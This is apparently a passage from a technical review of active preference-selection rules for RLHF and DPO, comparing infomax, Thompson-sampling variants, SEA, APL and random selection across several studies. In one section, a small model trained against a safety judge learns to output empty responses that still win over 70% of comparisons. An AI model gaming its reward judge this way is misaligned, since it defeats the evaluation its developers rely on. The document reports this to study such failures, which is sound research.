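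Infomax may also have become a better rule, because the policy gradually removes poor responses from the pool. If the starting policy in the five-response example generates all five equally often, a pool of 16 draws has a 94% chance of containing both C and D, the pair on which infomax wastes queries. If training moves the policy to its best form for the average rewards, with β equal to 1, that chance falls to 6%. Without C and D, infomax compares B with E, which was the most valuable query in the example.

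This filtering can also remove responses that are uncertain but promising, because the policy learns from a single estimate of each reward. E, the best response under one function in four, appears in 97% of the first pools and 46% of the later ones. With β at 0.5, it would appear in only 5%. Infomax can't select comparisons that include a response the policy no longer generates.

Other differences could also have helped. The pool is smaller than the 4,950 pairs in the earlier experiment, so it offers fewer odd ones. The larger ensemble measures disagreement more precisely. If its members' values are independent and roughly normal, the standard error of a variance estimate is about 14% of the variance with 100 members and 47% with ten. Dwaracherla and colleagues kept their embeddings fixed, but here the reward model's main network also learns from the choices, so it can develop features that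 matter to the judge.

The finished agent also uses the reward model differently. The policy learns from the lowest-scoring responses as well as the highest, so a comparison between two poor responses is more useful here than it was for the best-of-100 agent in 2024.

Asghari and colleagues report no ablation that separates these explanations. Running double Thompson sampling with the same ensemble and online training would show whether infomax now performs as well. Running both rules with pools of 16 and 100, or with the main network frozen, would help explain the result.

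### SEA: Thompson sampling with a learning policy

Liu and colleagues had already combined Thompson sampling with an online policy in 2024. Their agent, SEA (short for sample-efficient alignment), consists of a language model and an ensemble of small reward networks on top of a frozen pretrained model. It repeats five steps:

1. The current policy generates a pool of responses to a prompt.
2. The agent picks one ensemble member at random and takes the response that it scores highest.
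3. It picks an opponent by one of two rules, depending on the aim.
4. The judge compares the two responses, or a randomly chosen ensemble member does so in the judge's place.
5. The policy learns from the result by DPO or a similar method, and the ensemble learns only from the judge's choices.

When an agent learns from its users, SEA picks the opponent by double Thompson sampling. Liu and colleagues warn that this method can keep trying responses whose estimated rewards are high with little uncertainty and neglect others that might be better. When paid annotators supply the choices, SEA uses the hybrid rule described earlier and picks the opponent whose comparison with the first response is most uncertain.

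In the five-response example, the second rule compares B with E half the time, and A with E and D with E a quarter of the time each. The average value of its first query is 0.18, compared with 0.16 for double Thompson sampling and zero for infomax. It never compares A with B, because comparing either of them with E is more informative.

The ensemble's comparisons in step 4, like the extra graded pairs in the DeepMind algorithm, give the policy more training for each answer from the judge. They also draw the policy towards responses that individual ensemble members rate highly, which could keep a response like E in the pool after its average score has fallen.

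#### How much did active selection add?

The researchers trained summarization models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using three policy training methods. Preferences were labeled with an existing reward model, and the response with the higher score always won, so the labels contained no noise. SEA beat passive online training at every size and with every method. In the comparison of query counts, it reached the same win rates with a fifth to a half as many queries.

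This is a better measure of exploration than the tenfold figure because both agents learned online, but it still includes the gain from the ensemble's own comparisons. Liu and colleagues measured the two gains separately, using the smallest model and DPO. Active selection alone improved on passive sampling, and adding the ensemble's comparisons improved the agent further. The first improvement is about as close as either study comes to isolating the effect of choosing pairs.

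If exploration contributed a factor of 2 to 5 in the DeepMind experiment too, online learning would also have contributed a factor of about 2 to 5. This is a rough guess because the models, tasks and selection rules differ, and some other online experiments found almost no gain from active selection.

Another variant copied the 2024 DeepMind design, with active queries, a fixed policy and best-of-N for the final answers. It stopped improving once the ensemble had converged. When the policy is fixed, ranking its candidates better eventually stops helping, no matter how the comparisons are chosen. Variants that also used best-of-N but trained the policy did not have this limit.

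SEA also comes closest to directly comparing infomax and double Thompson sampling while the policy learns. Picking the most uncertain pair led to a better final policy than double Thompson sampling, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues found the opposite order. This fits the idea that infomax benefits when the policy learns, but the weak DPO updates that Liu and colleagues suspect could also explain the result. Such updates may matter less in an algorithm that trains the policy through a separate reward model.

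Their uncertainty rule also differed slightly from infomax, because it used the variance of the score gap instead of the variance of the win probability. In the five-response example, it would select D and E, with a variance of 10.7, over C and D, with a variance of 9. Like D-optimal design, it can also use queries on a lead that is safe but uncertain in size, such as A's over C, so infomax itself might have done better.

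The choice of judge changed some of the results. With the noise-free reward model, APL, an earlier active method that selects pairs by the reward gap DPO implies, had a clear advantage at 1 billion parameters and almost none at 6.9 billion. XPO helped slightly at the smallest size and fell short at the larger ones. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the responses, APL started ahead of passive online training but then fell behind it, while XPO finished ahead of passive training. The curves were noisier with this judge, but SEA still learned fastest and finished with the highest win rate.

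## Does data that improves the reward model also improve the agent?

The experiments so far measured how well an agent performed when it used each selection rule. A developer may instead want a dataset of comparisons for training other models later. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) tested nine selection rules for this purpose. It used each rule's dataset to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with DPO. The two results sometimes differed sharply. Infomax's data produced a reward model about as good as the one from random selection, but a clearly worse language model. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on both tests. The rules that did well on both tests each paired a response that looked good with one that looked bad.

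### One dataset, two tests

The main experiment used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Each prompt went through four steps:

1. Thirty open models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each generated a response.
2. An ensemble of 20 small networks scored the responses, using the features of an existing reward model whose weights stayed fixed.
3. The selection rule picked two of the 30 responses.
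4. A large language model, Qwen3 235B, scored both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average won.

The researchers updated the ensemble after every 64 prompts. Once the dataset was complete, they set the ensemble aside and used the data to train a new reward model and a new language model, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. They tested the reward model on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a reward model recognises better responses, and the language model on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat.

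Two of the nine rules were new. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws the scores at random twice and pairs the best response under one draw with the worst under the other. DeltaUCB sets an upper and a lower bound for each response, a fixed number of standard deviations above and below its average score. It then picks the pair with the largest gap between one response's upper bound and the other's lower bound, which is the largest quality gap that is plausible under the ensemble.

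Both rules seem to waste queries in the earlier five-response example. If each draw is one of the four reward functions, double reversed Thompson sampling compares A or B with C or D in 75% of queries and E with C or D in the rest. Every function ranks A and B above C and D, so most of these queries give the ensemble almost no information. DeltaUCB also compares A or B with C or D if its bounds are one standard deviation from the average.

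The table shows how much each dataset improved on the starting model, which scored 0.506 on the language benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The last two columns give the judge's average scores for the responses in each dataset.

| Rule | Language model gain | Reward model gain | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
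| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Fixed pair of models | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 | 4.9 | 1.6 |

The fixed-pair method always labels Qwen3 32B's response as better than Qwen3 0.6B's, without using the judge. The rule in the last row requires the judge to score all 30 responses to every prompt, but double reversed Thompson sampling did about as well with only two scored per prompt.

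Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 on the language benchmarks and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as too small to count. Infomax's reward model scored 0.019 higher than random selection's, just under the threshold, but its language model scored 0.030 lower, nearly four times the threshold. On three other sets of prompts, the difference between the reward models varied from 0.031 in infomax's favour to 0.054 against it, while infomax's language model was worse on all three, by 0.021 to 0.032.

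Across all nine rules, the rank correlation between the reward model's gain and the agent's gain is only about 0.2, but it rises to about 0.7 without the fixed pair. With that large exception, data that improves the reward model more also tends to improve the agent more, though nine rules are too few for a precise estimate.

### How solid are the gains?

Melikidze and colleagues reran the two new rules with five random seeds. Double reversed Thompson sampling gained an average of 0.114 on the language benchmarks and 0.277 on RewardBench 2, and DeltaUCB gained 0.101 and 0.282. All four averages are below the values in the table. The reward-model gains are level with random selection's 0.278, but the gains on the language benchmarks are still more than twice random selection's.

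Tuning may explain part of the drop. The researchers tried 12 combinations of ensemble settings for each active rule and chose the best one separately for each test. The highest of 12 noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Random selection doesn't use the ensemble, so it had no such settings to tune.

The chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, also has a large influence on the average. It provides about half of the gain from double reversed Thompson sampling. Without it, the gains in the table would be 0.083 for that method, 0.077 for the fixed pair and 0.036 for random selection.

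With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons from either new rule produced a better language model than 60,000 from random selection, infomax or double Thompson sampling. Reward modelling needed about 40,000 comparisons to match a full dataset collected without active selection. The new rules don't save computation, because 30 models still have to answer every prompt. Generating the responses took about 600 GPU-hours, compared with 32 for the selection loop.

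It is also unclear how much the ensemble's uncertainty contributed, because none of the nine rules simply pairs the highest average score with the lowest. Testing such a rule would show whether the gain comes from exploration or just from large score gaps.

### The quality-gap hypothesis

Melikidze and colleagues based the new rules on a hypothesis from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025). *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak response to an even weaker one, even if it can already write better responses than both. The improvement would come from the quality gap, or delta, between the two.

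An experiment on bold headings shows the effect. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, wrote 5.9 bold headings per response on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two raised the average to 81, although no training response contained more than three. DPO on pairs in which both responses had three headings left it at about 6.

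Geng and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear classifier, the student, that learns from two teachers. Training moves the student's weights towards the stronger teacher's and away from the weaker one's, so errors that the teachers share cancel out. For example, with more than 2,000 input dimensions, at least 90% of pairs of teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate would improve a student that is 80% accurate.

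They then built 21 preference datasets by pairing Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and always labelling the larger model's response as preferred. The trained model's performance rose with the average quality gap between the paired responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on pairs from the 72-billion-parameter model and the 32- or 14-billion one left the model worse than it was before training.

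#### Why two strong answers are a poor lesson

Double Thompson sampling found good responses, and its preferred ones scored slightly higher than those of double reversed Thompson sampling. But its rejected responses were nearly as good, so the average gap between the two was only 0.27 points, compared with 0.96 for random selection and 2.78 for double reversed Thompson sampling. DPO trains the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. If both are correct and complete, these effects largely cancel for those qualities, and the remaining differences may be in wording or layout.

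Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses are independent draws:

new probability ∝ reference probability × (frequency among chosen / frequency among rejected)^(1/β)

Suppose β is 1, all correct responses count alike, and 95% of chosen responses are correct. If 90% of rejected responses are also correct, training roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer. If only 10% are correct, it multiplies them by about 170. If chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution, the policy doesn't change.

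Pan and colleagues nevertheless argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. In their experiments, improving the chosen responses consistently helped, while changing the quality of the rejected ones had little effect. The quality of the chosen responses can't be the whole explanation here, because double Thompson sampling had better chosen responses than random selection and still did worse. The findings are compatible if the rejected responses only need to be different enough from the chosen ones. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes a literature divided between favoring large quality gaps and favoring fine-grained differences.

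The most direct evidence for the gap comes from changing the pool of models while keeping the selection rule the same. Double reversed Thompson sampling gained 0.112 on the language benchmarks with all 30 models, but only 0.017 with the 15 largest, about the same as infomax. It gained 0.073 with the 15 smallest and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest. The rule therefore needed weak responses to succeed.

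*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes the same problem. Replacing the response generators with stronger models brought no improvement, probably because the chosen and rejected responses had become too similar. Lowering the quality of the rejected responses solved the problem.

The size of the gap still does not fully explain the results. In the heading experiment, a difference of one heading had a very large effect, perhaps because the difference was in the same direction in every pair. Geng and colleagues' plateau at a gap of 0.55 also seems to conflict with the large advantage of a 2.78-point gap over the 0.96-point gap from random selection. Part of the conflict comes from how the gaps are measured. Geng and colleagues average the larger model's score minus the smaller one's, including pairs in which the smaller model did better. Melikidze and colleagues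 average the winner's score minus the loser's, which is positive even for two equally good models.

### How much of this is label noise?

Melikidze and colleagues also suggest that large gaps give a less noisy training signal. If the judge's points were Bradley–Terry scores, the judge would prefer the worse response about 38% of the time at infomax's average gap of 0.51 and about 6% of the time at double reversed Thompson sampling's average gap of 2.78.

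However, in this experiment the response with the higher score always won, and the judge ran at a temperature of zero, which removes random sampling from its scores. The 38% and 5% therefore don't describe errors here.

The judge could still make systematic mistakes. It agreed with human preferences on AlpacaEval 2 only 62.7% of the time, and it probably makes more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. These mistakes may explain some of the loss from small gaps, but Pan and colleagues' formula predicts a weak signal even with perfect labels. Relabelling the same pairs with a more accurate judge would help separate the two causes. Human raters would also add random noise, which would put close pairs at a further disadvantage.

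Training on close pairs may also harm the model. When Geng and colleagues paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. They suspect this is especially damaging when both responses are much better than the model being trained can write, because training then suppresses good behaviour. Double Thompson sampling mostly selected responses from large, recent models, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on its data carries the same risk.

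### Why the fixed pair fails as reward-model data

The fixed pair had a large quality gap and gave the best result with DPO, but it produced a far worse reward model than random selection did. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, since every comparison involves the same two models.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how this creates a shortcut. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%. If the two models' choices are independent, a classifier that looks only at bullet points can identify the preferred response with an accuracy of

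½ + ½ × |0.8 − 0.2| = 80%

Collecting more data from the same pair of models doesn't make bullet points less predictive of which response is preferred. With many models, bullet points sometimes appear in the preferred response and sometimes in the rejected one, so they predict the label less well. A reward model that has learned to favor one model's style will do poorly on RewardBench 2 if style doesn't indicate quality there.

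The same shortcut should also harm DPO, and Curci and colleagues found that it did. On average, a 1-billion-parameter model gained 4.8 percentage points from multi-model data with a language-model judge but lost 0.1 points with fixed pairs. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, however, the fixed pair came first. Curci and colleagues trained different models, used a length-normalised version of DPO and left out AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark on which Melikidze and colleagues' fixed pair gained most. But that fixed pair also beat random selection on the other three benchmarks, so the missing benchmark can't fully explain the conflict.

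### Other training methods change the ranking

Melikidze and colleagues also trained language models on the same datasets with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. IPO maximises the win rate against a fixed policy. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference policy, and trains the model to score the preferred response higher than the other by a margin. The table shows the average gains on the four language benchmarks.

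| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| Fixed pair of models | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |

Random selection and double Thompson sampling did much better with these methods, but only with large datasets. Double reversed Thompson sampling beat random selection by 0.081 with DPO, 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. The last difference is about one standard deviation across seeds, so it could easily be chance. The new rules still reached their best results with far fewer comparisons.

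The averages don't show some losses on individual benchmarks. With SimPO, double Thompson sampling gained 0.536 on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 0.147 on instruction following and 0.058 on mathematics. Infomax with IPO reduced the mathematics score from 0.758 to almost zero, which suggests that training broke the model.

These results show that how little a model learns from close pairs depends partly on how it is trained. The researchers tuned each training method once, on the original UltraFeedback comparisons, and used the same settings for every selection rule. The best settings for pairs with a gap of 0.27 may differ considerably from those for a gap of 2.78. Tuning DPO separately for each dataset would show how much of double Thompson sampling's deficit remains.

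### Why double Thompson sampling could win before and lose here

Double Thompson sampling was the best rule in Dwaracherla and colleagues' 2024 experiment. Their best-of-100 agent mainly had to rank the strongest candidates, and it was not trained with DPO, which makes only weak updates on close pairs. The learner may matter just as much. In that experiment, the same ensemble chose the queries and the agent's final responses, so skipping comparisons it could already predict reduced the number of labels needed. Melikidze and colleagues trained new models on the data. Their ensemble started with features from a trained reward model, which probably helped it recognise weak responses early. Double Thompson sampling then left those responses out, although a new model may still need to learn why they are weak. Double reversed Thompson sampling keeps including them.

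This would also explain why double Thompson sampling's data produced a poor reward model, which the limitations of DPO cannot explain. The explanation fits infomax less well, because infomax also avoids predictable comparisons, yet its data produced a reward model as good as random selection's. But infomax chose many middling responses from small, erratic models, so its data covered a part of the quality range that was underrepresented in double Thompson sampling's data. Testing the original ensembles on RewardBench 2 would show whether double Thompson sampling's data had worked better for its own reward model than for the new one.

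The 2026 version of the rule also explores differently, drawing each response's score separately from a uniform distribution between its bounds instead of drawing one reward function for the whole pool. In the five-response example, bounds one standard deviation from the average put A and B between 1.5 and 2 and E between −2.9 and 1.4. E can never come first, so the rule always compares A with B, whereas the 2024 version would include E in 58% of queries. Melikidze and colleagues also tried bounds of two standard deviations, which would let E come first in about a fifth of draws, but one standard deviation worked better. Too little exploration is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the loss.

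Their infomax has a related weakness, because it calculates the range of possible win probabilities from separate bounds on the two responses' scores. If every ensemble member scores one response exactly one point above the other but the members disagree about the overall level, the range is wide even though they agree on the comparison. The 2024 version would measure no disagreement in this case.

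The new rules were tested on a pool of 30 models of very different strength, and most of their advantage disappeared when the pool contained only large models. Candidates that all come from one policy may not differ as widely, especially once the policy has improved.

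## When does random selection do as well?

When a single policy writes all the candidates, two picked at random might teach it about as much as two picked carefully. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. It compared random selection with active preference learning (APL), one of the methods in Liu and colleagues' experiments. APL gave no consistent gain in win rate, and each cycle of querying and training took about 20 times as long. This is good evidence against APL in online DPO, but much weaker evidence against active selection in general.

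### What APL selects

Oh and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on good example responses, then trained it further with online DPO. They took 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness and helpfulness, both from Anthropic's data, and general instruction following, from UltraFeedback. The judges included three reward models (the small DeBERTa, the stronger Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver) and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. They ran each combination of model, judge and selection rule with three random seeds.

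APL works in two stages:

1. It estimates the entropy of the policy's responses to each prompt and keeps the prompts with the highest values, where the policy is least sure what to write.
2. Among the candidate pairs for those prompts, it picks the ones with the largest gap between the rewards that DPO implies.

The paper describes APL as uncertainty-based, but the second stage picks the pairs that the policy ranks most confidently. If the implied rewards matched the average scores in the five-response example, APL would compare either A or B with either C or D, even though all four reward functions already agree on the winner. The rule is meant to catch confident mistakes, which DPO corrects most strongly.

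### Did APL raise the win rate?

The study contains 27 direct comparisons between the two rules. The table groups them by task and type of judge.

| Task and judges | Comparisons | Random ahead | APL ahead | Average APL lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, reward models | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 3 | 3 | 0 | −9.7 |
| Helpfulness, reward models | 6 | 5 | 1 | −6.2 |
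| Instruction following, reward models | 6 | 3 | 3 | −5.6 |
| Instruction following, GPT-5 family | 3 | 3 | 0 | −5.5 |

Random selection led in 17 comparisons, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. With the full GPT-5 model as the judge, APL did slightly worse than the model before DPO, with a win rate of 49.0%, while random selection reached 54.7%.

In seven of the 27 comparisons, results on standard benchmarks varied so much between seeds that training probably broke the model in at least one run. These seven include some of the largest differences between APL and random selection. Random selection led in 16 of the other 20 comparisons, and its average lead across all 20 was 5.7 points. APL led in the remaining four by two points or less. "No consistent gain" therefore understates how poorly APL did in runs that trained normally.

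### Win rates that hide a collapse

The judge that labelled the training pairs also measured the win rate, so a policy could score well by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Oh and colleagues examined one run of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, trained with the Beaver judge. The model's responses averaged 206 characters at the start, 59 after 200 training steps and 4 after 300. From step 500 on, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. Beaver scores safety, and an empty response contains nothing harmful.

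To detect such failures, they also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. With the DeBERTa judge on the harmlessness task, random selection gave Qwen3-1.7B a win rate of 97.9%, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. With APL, the win rate was 96.7% and accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

APL's clearest benefit also appeared in these measurements. When Gemma-2B learned harmlessness from Beaver, its accuracy changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points under random selection and by +0.06 ± 0.36 under APL (mean ± standard deviation across seeds). Two runs that each lost about 0.4 points and a third that lost 28 would give almost exactly the figures for random selection. The average therefore reflects an occasional large loss, and most runs probably lost very little. APL also had the higher average win rate, 75.9% against 54.9%.

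The benefit did not extend to every task. On instruction following with the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B's score changed by −9.42 ± 18.90 points under APL and +1.11 ± 0.57 under random selection. With the Skywork judge on the same task, two of the three models seem to have had a run collapse under each rule.

Nine of the study's 54 accuracy results have a standard deviation above 10 points, and each is consistent with one of its three runs having collapsed. Six of the nine occurred under random selection and three under APL. If collapse were equally likely under both rules, a split at least this uneven would happen about half the time. APL may make training more stable, but these runs don't show that it does.

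### Does APL simply train the policy less?

One mechanism could explain both the lower win rates and any gain in stability. As explained earlier, the strength of a DPO update depends on how surprising the judge's choice is. Let P be the policy's predicted probability that its favoured response wins, and q the share of such pairs in which that response actually loses. The average strength is

(1 − q) × (1 − P) + q × P

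An implied gap of 2 gives a P of 0.88. If this confidence is justified, the favourite loses 12% of the time and the average strength is 0.21. A pair with even odds always has a strength of 0.5. APL's confident pairs would average more than 0.5 only if the policy's favourite lost more than half the time.

The two responses in a confident pair may also differ more, which would offset part of the loss. Still, a policy that usually ranks pairs correctly will learn little from labels that confirm its rankings. APL would then act like a lower learning rate, with smaller gains and perhaps fewer collapses. Running random selection with a lower learning rate would test this, as would measuring how far each policy moved from its reference. Oh and colleagues did not report either test.

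They suggest instead that modern models learn so much before preference training that these models need little steering, and that responses from the current policy are already good training material. Random pairs would then provide enough variety with almost no effort. This is plausible, but they did not vary the diversity of the pool or compare strong and weak starting models under otherwise identical conditions.

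### Why did APL work in 2024?

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) introduced APL and found that it helped. The experiments used two models with about 0.8 billion parameters each, one to complete movie reviews in a positive tone and the other to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the reviews with the starting model's and the summaries with human-written ones. The table shows average win rates, in percent, over nine seeds.

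| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Implied gap only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Reviews | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

On reviews, the two-stage rule did slightly better with 512 labels than random selection with 768, a data-efficiency ratio of about 1.5. Entropy alone was little better than random selection, so most of the gain came from the implied gap. The standard errors were about one point or less, so the differences on reviews are hard to attribute to chance.

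The selection rules made no difference to the first 128 labels because the policy is still the same as its reference at that point. DPO therefore implies a reward of zero for every response, so the second stage can't rank them.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. Muldrew and colleagues generated one pair for each of 2,048 or 4,000 prompts and labelled only 128 of them per round. They used their rule mainly to choose prompts, from a much larger set than a single candidate pool. Their budgets were also far smaller, and the advantage on reviews was already shrinking as they collected more labels.

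The training procedure may matter most. After each round, Muldrew and colleagues reset the model to its starting weights and retrained it on all the comparisons so far. A reset model scores both responses in a pair equally, so every update starts at a strength of 0.5, even for pairs that the previous model had ranked confidently and correctly. In the later study, the policy kept its weights and learned from pairs it had just ranked confidently. This explanation would fit the results of Melikidze and colleagues, whose rules for finding large quality gaps also produced data for training new models.

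But resetting can't be the whole explanation. In Liu and colleagues' online experiments, APL's advantage nearly disappeared with the largest model, which suggests that model size matters too. Muldrew and colleagues also describe preliminary results without resets as promising. Running both training procedures on the same model would separate the two effects.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule, on two datasets and models of at most 7 billion parameters. They did not test code or long reasoning. More importantly for exploration, APL has no ensemble or other measure of epistemic uncertainty, so it can't distinguish a confident ranking based on many comparisons from one based on none. Infomax and double Thompson sampling can at least attempt this, so APL's failure is weak evidence about them.

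### Older results from robotics

Random queries were already competitive before researchers applied these methods to language models. In the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from comparisons of short video clips. They chose the clips for which the predictions of an ensemble of reward models differed most. When they compared this method with random queries, it made performance worse in some tasks.

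Results on B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Kimin Lee and colleagues, were more favourable to active selection. The benchmark used simulated judges, some of which made human-like mistakes. Rules based on ensemble disagreement or entropy generally did better than uniform random selection, but rules for choosing varied queries did not. So even in robotics, whether active selection beat random selection depended on the task and the rule.

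### When passive sampling fails in theory

Xie and colleagues proved that online DPO can take a number of rounds exponential in 1/β to find a good response. To see where the exponential comes from, suppose the reference policy almost always generates response A, but with a small probability p generates response B, whose reward is higher by Δ.

1. Moving nearly all the probability to B earns Δ but costs about β × ln(1/p) in KL penalty.
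2. The net gain is half of Δ when p = exp(−Δ / (2β)).
3. Each query draws two responses, so after 1/(2p) queries there is still a 37% chance that B has never appeared.
4. Until it does, the judge only compares A with itself. The policy learns nothing and stays where it is.

Substituting the second step into the third gives a wait of ½ × exp(Δ / (2β)) queries. When Δ is 1/4, the wait is ½ × exp(1 / (8β)) queries and the lost gain is 1/8, as in Xie and colleagues' theorem. A small β makes the problem worse because even a very improbable response becomes worth moving to.

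Drawing from the current policy doesn't help here, because that policy is still the reference policy. Selecting from a candidate pool helps only a little. A random pair from a pool of 16 includes a given response one time in eight, so a rule that picked B whenever it appeared would shorten the wait eightfold. Halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 lengthens the wait about 500-fold. The theorem is therefore mainly an argument for changing what the policy generates. Exploration bonuses attempt this, although Li and colleagues dispute that bonuses based on the usual theory achieve it.

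### When greedy sampling is enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reaches a more favourable conclusion. Its "greedy" policy maximises the current reward estimate minus the KL penalty, with no bonus for uncertainty. This policy still draws its responses at random, unlike the Boltzmann rule at zero temperature, which is also called greedy. Each query pairs one response from this policy with one from the reference policy.

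The total regret of this method grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Here regret means the shortfall from the best KL-regularised policy. The reasoning has two main steps:

1. The KL penalty makes the best policy change gradually as the reward estimates change. An average squared error of e² in those estimates therefore costs at most about e² / β.
2. The squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t rounds. Adding 1/t over all the rounds gives a logarithm.

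Without the penalty, a tiny error can switch the policy from the best response to another one. The upper bound on the loss is then proportional to e instead of e², and the bound on the total loss grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

The proof assumes a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, with rewards between 0 and 1. A similar result holds for preferences that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Because rewards are between 0 and 1, the best policy can make a response at most exp(1/β) times as probable as the reference policy does. The reference policy therefore generates, at least occasionally, every response that the best policy generates often.

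The same factor also multiplies the regret bound. The factor is about 2.7 when β is 1, 22,000 when β is 0.1, and 5 × 10²¹ when β is 0.02. The two theorems are compatible because the greedy method would also have to wait for B in the example with A and B, and its bound is large enough to allow for that wait. The paper leaves open whether the exponential factor is necessary, but the example suggests that some such factor is unavoidable in the worst case.

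The paper's simulations used a β of 1 and only six possible responses. Greedy sampling and optimistic methods improved at nearly the same rate, though greedy sampling had slightly higher regret. These conditions are easy for greedy sampling. When β is 1, a response that the reference policy generates 1% of the time should never be generated more than 2.7% of the time, so a learner loses little by ignoring it.

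#### Finding only the best response

A guarantee can be stronger if the agent only has to return the response that its reward model ranks first. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, calls the reward lost by doing so "temperature-zero regret". For online greedy learning, the expected total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. For offline learning from pairs that the reference policy generated, the bound on the expected regret shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. If 1,000 comparisons reduced the bound from 1 to 0.01, then 2,000 would reduce it to 0.0001, whereas a bound proportional to 1/n would only halve from 0.01 to 0.005.

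The crucial assumption is a minimum gap between the best and second-best responses under every reward function the learner considers. Small errors then can't change which response comes first, and the loss drops to zero once the data have ruled out the functions that rank a different response first. Language tasks rarely have such a gap, since "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." are almost equally good. Kang interprets the condition as applying to differences that users would notice. Confusing two nearly equal responses does little harm, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

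This result also depends on coverage. The guarantee concerns the best response among those the reference policy can generate, and the exponential rate can be very slow if the policy rarely generates that response. This result and the one on greedy sampling establish how fast passive or greedy data collection can be, but active selection of better pairs could still cut the number of labels by a useful constant factor.

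### Pool diversity, coverage and cost

The share of useful pairs in the candidate pool limits how much data any selection rule can save. Suppose a fraction f of the pairs are equally informative and the rest teach the agent nothing. A perfect rule then has a data-efficiency ratio of 1/f over random selection, which is 2 if half the pairs are useful and 20 if 5% are. When most pairs from the current policy are useful, even a perfect rule gains little, and an imperfect one can easily lose that gain by favouring odd or repetitive pairs.

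Selection can help or hurt more when the pool is more diverse. With the 30-model pool and DPO, random selection beat infomax and double Thompson sampling but did clearly worse than the rules that sought large quality gaps. Selection can still help when the pool comes from one strong policy. In Asghari and colleagues' online experiment, the agent that used infomax outperformed the one that used random pairs, although its reward model was also more flexible.

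How well random selection does also depends on the starting policy's coverage of good responses. If the policy often generates them, random pairs will include them. If a good response appears in many pools but makes up only a small part of each, a rule that favours promising responses can save many queries. If it almost never appears, developers need a better starting policy, different prompts or an exploration bonus.

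The remaining question is whether the saved labels are worth the extra computation. An active rule reduces the total cost if

data-efficiency ratio > (label cost + compute per label, active) / (label cost + compute per label, random)

Oh and colleagues measured 181 seconds per cycle for APL and 9 seconds for random selection on an Nvidia H200 processor. If each cycle labels 64 pairs and the processor costs $4 an hour, computation costs about 0.3 cents per label with APL and 0.02 cents with random selection. When a person charges $1 per comparison, APL breaks even if random selection needs 1.003 times as many labels to do equally well. The break-even ratio rises to about 3.6 when labels from a language model cost a tenth of a cent each, and to 20 when labels are free.

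The twentyfold overhead makes APL a poor choice when a cheap model acts as the judge. With human labelers, the overhead would hardly matter if APL actually reduced the number of labels needed. Overhead this large is also not typical of active selection. Asghari and colleagues' exploring agent used a small ensemble and generated no more candidates than their random agent.

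## How should exploration rules be compared across starting points?

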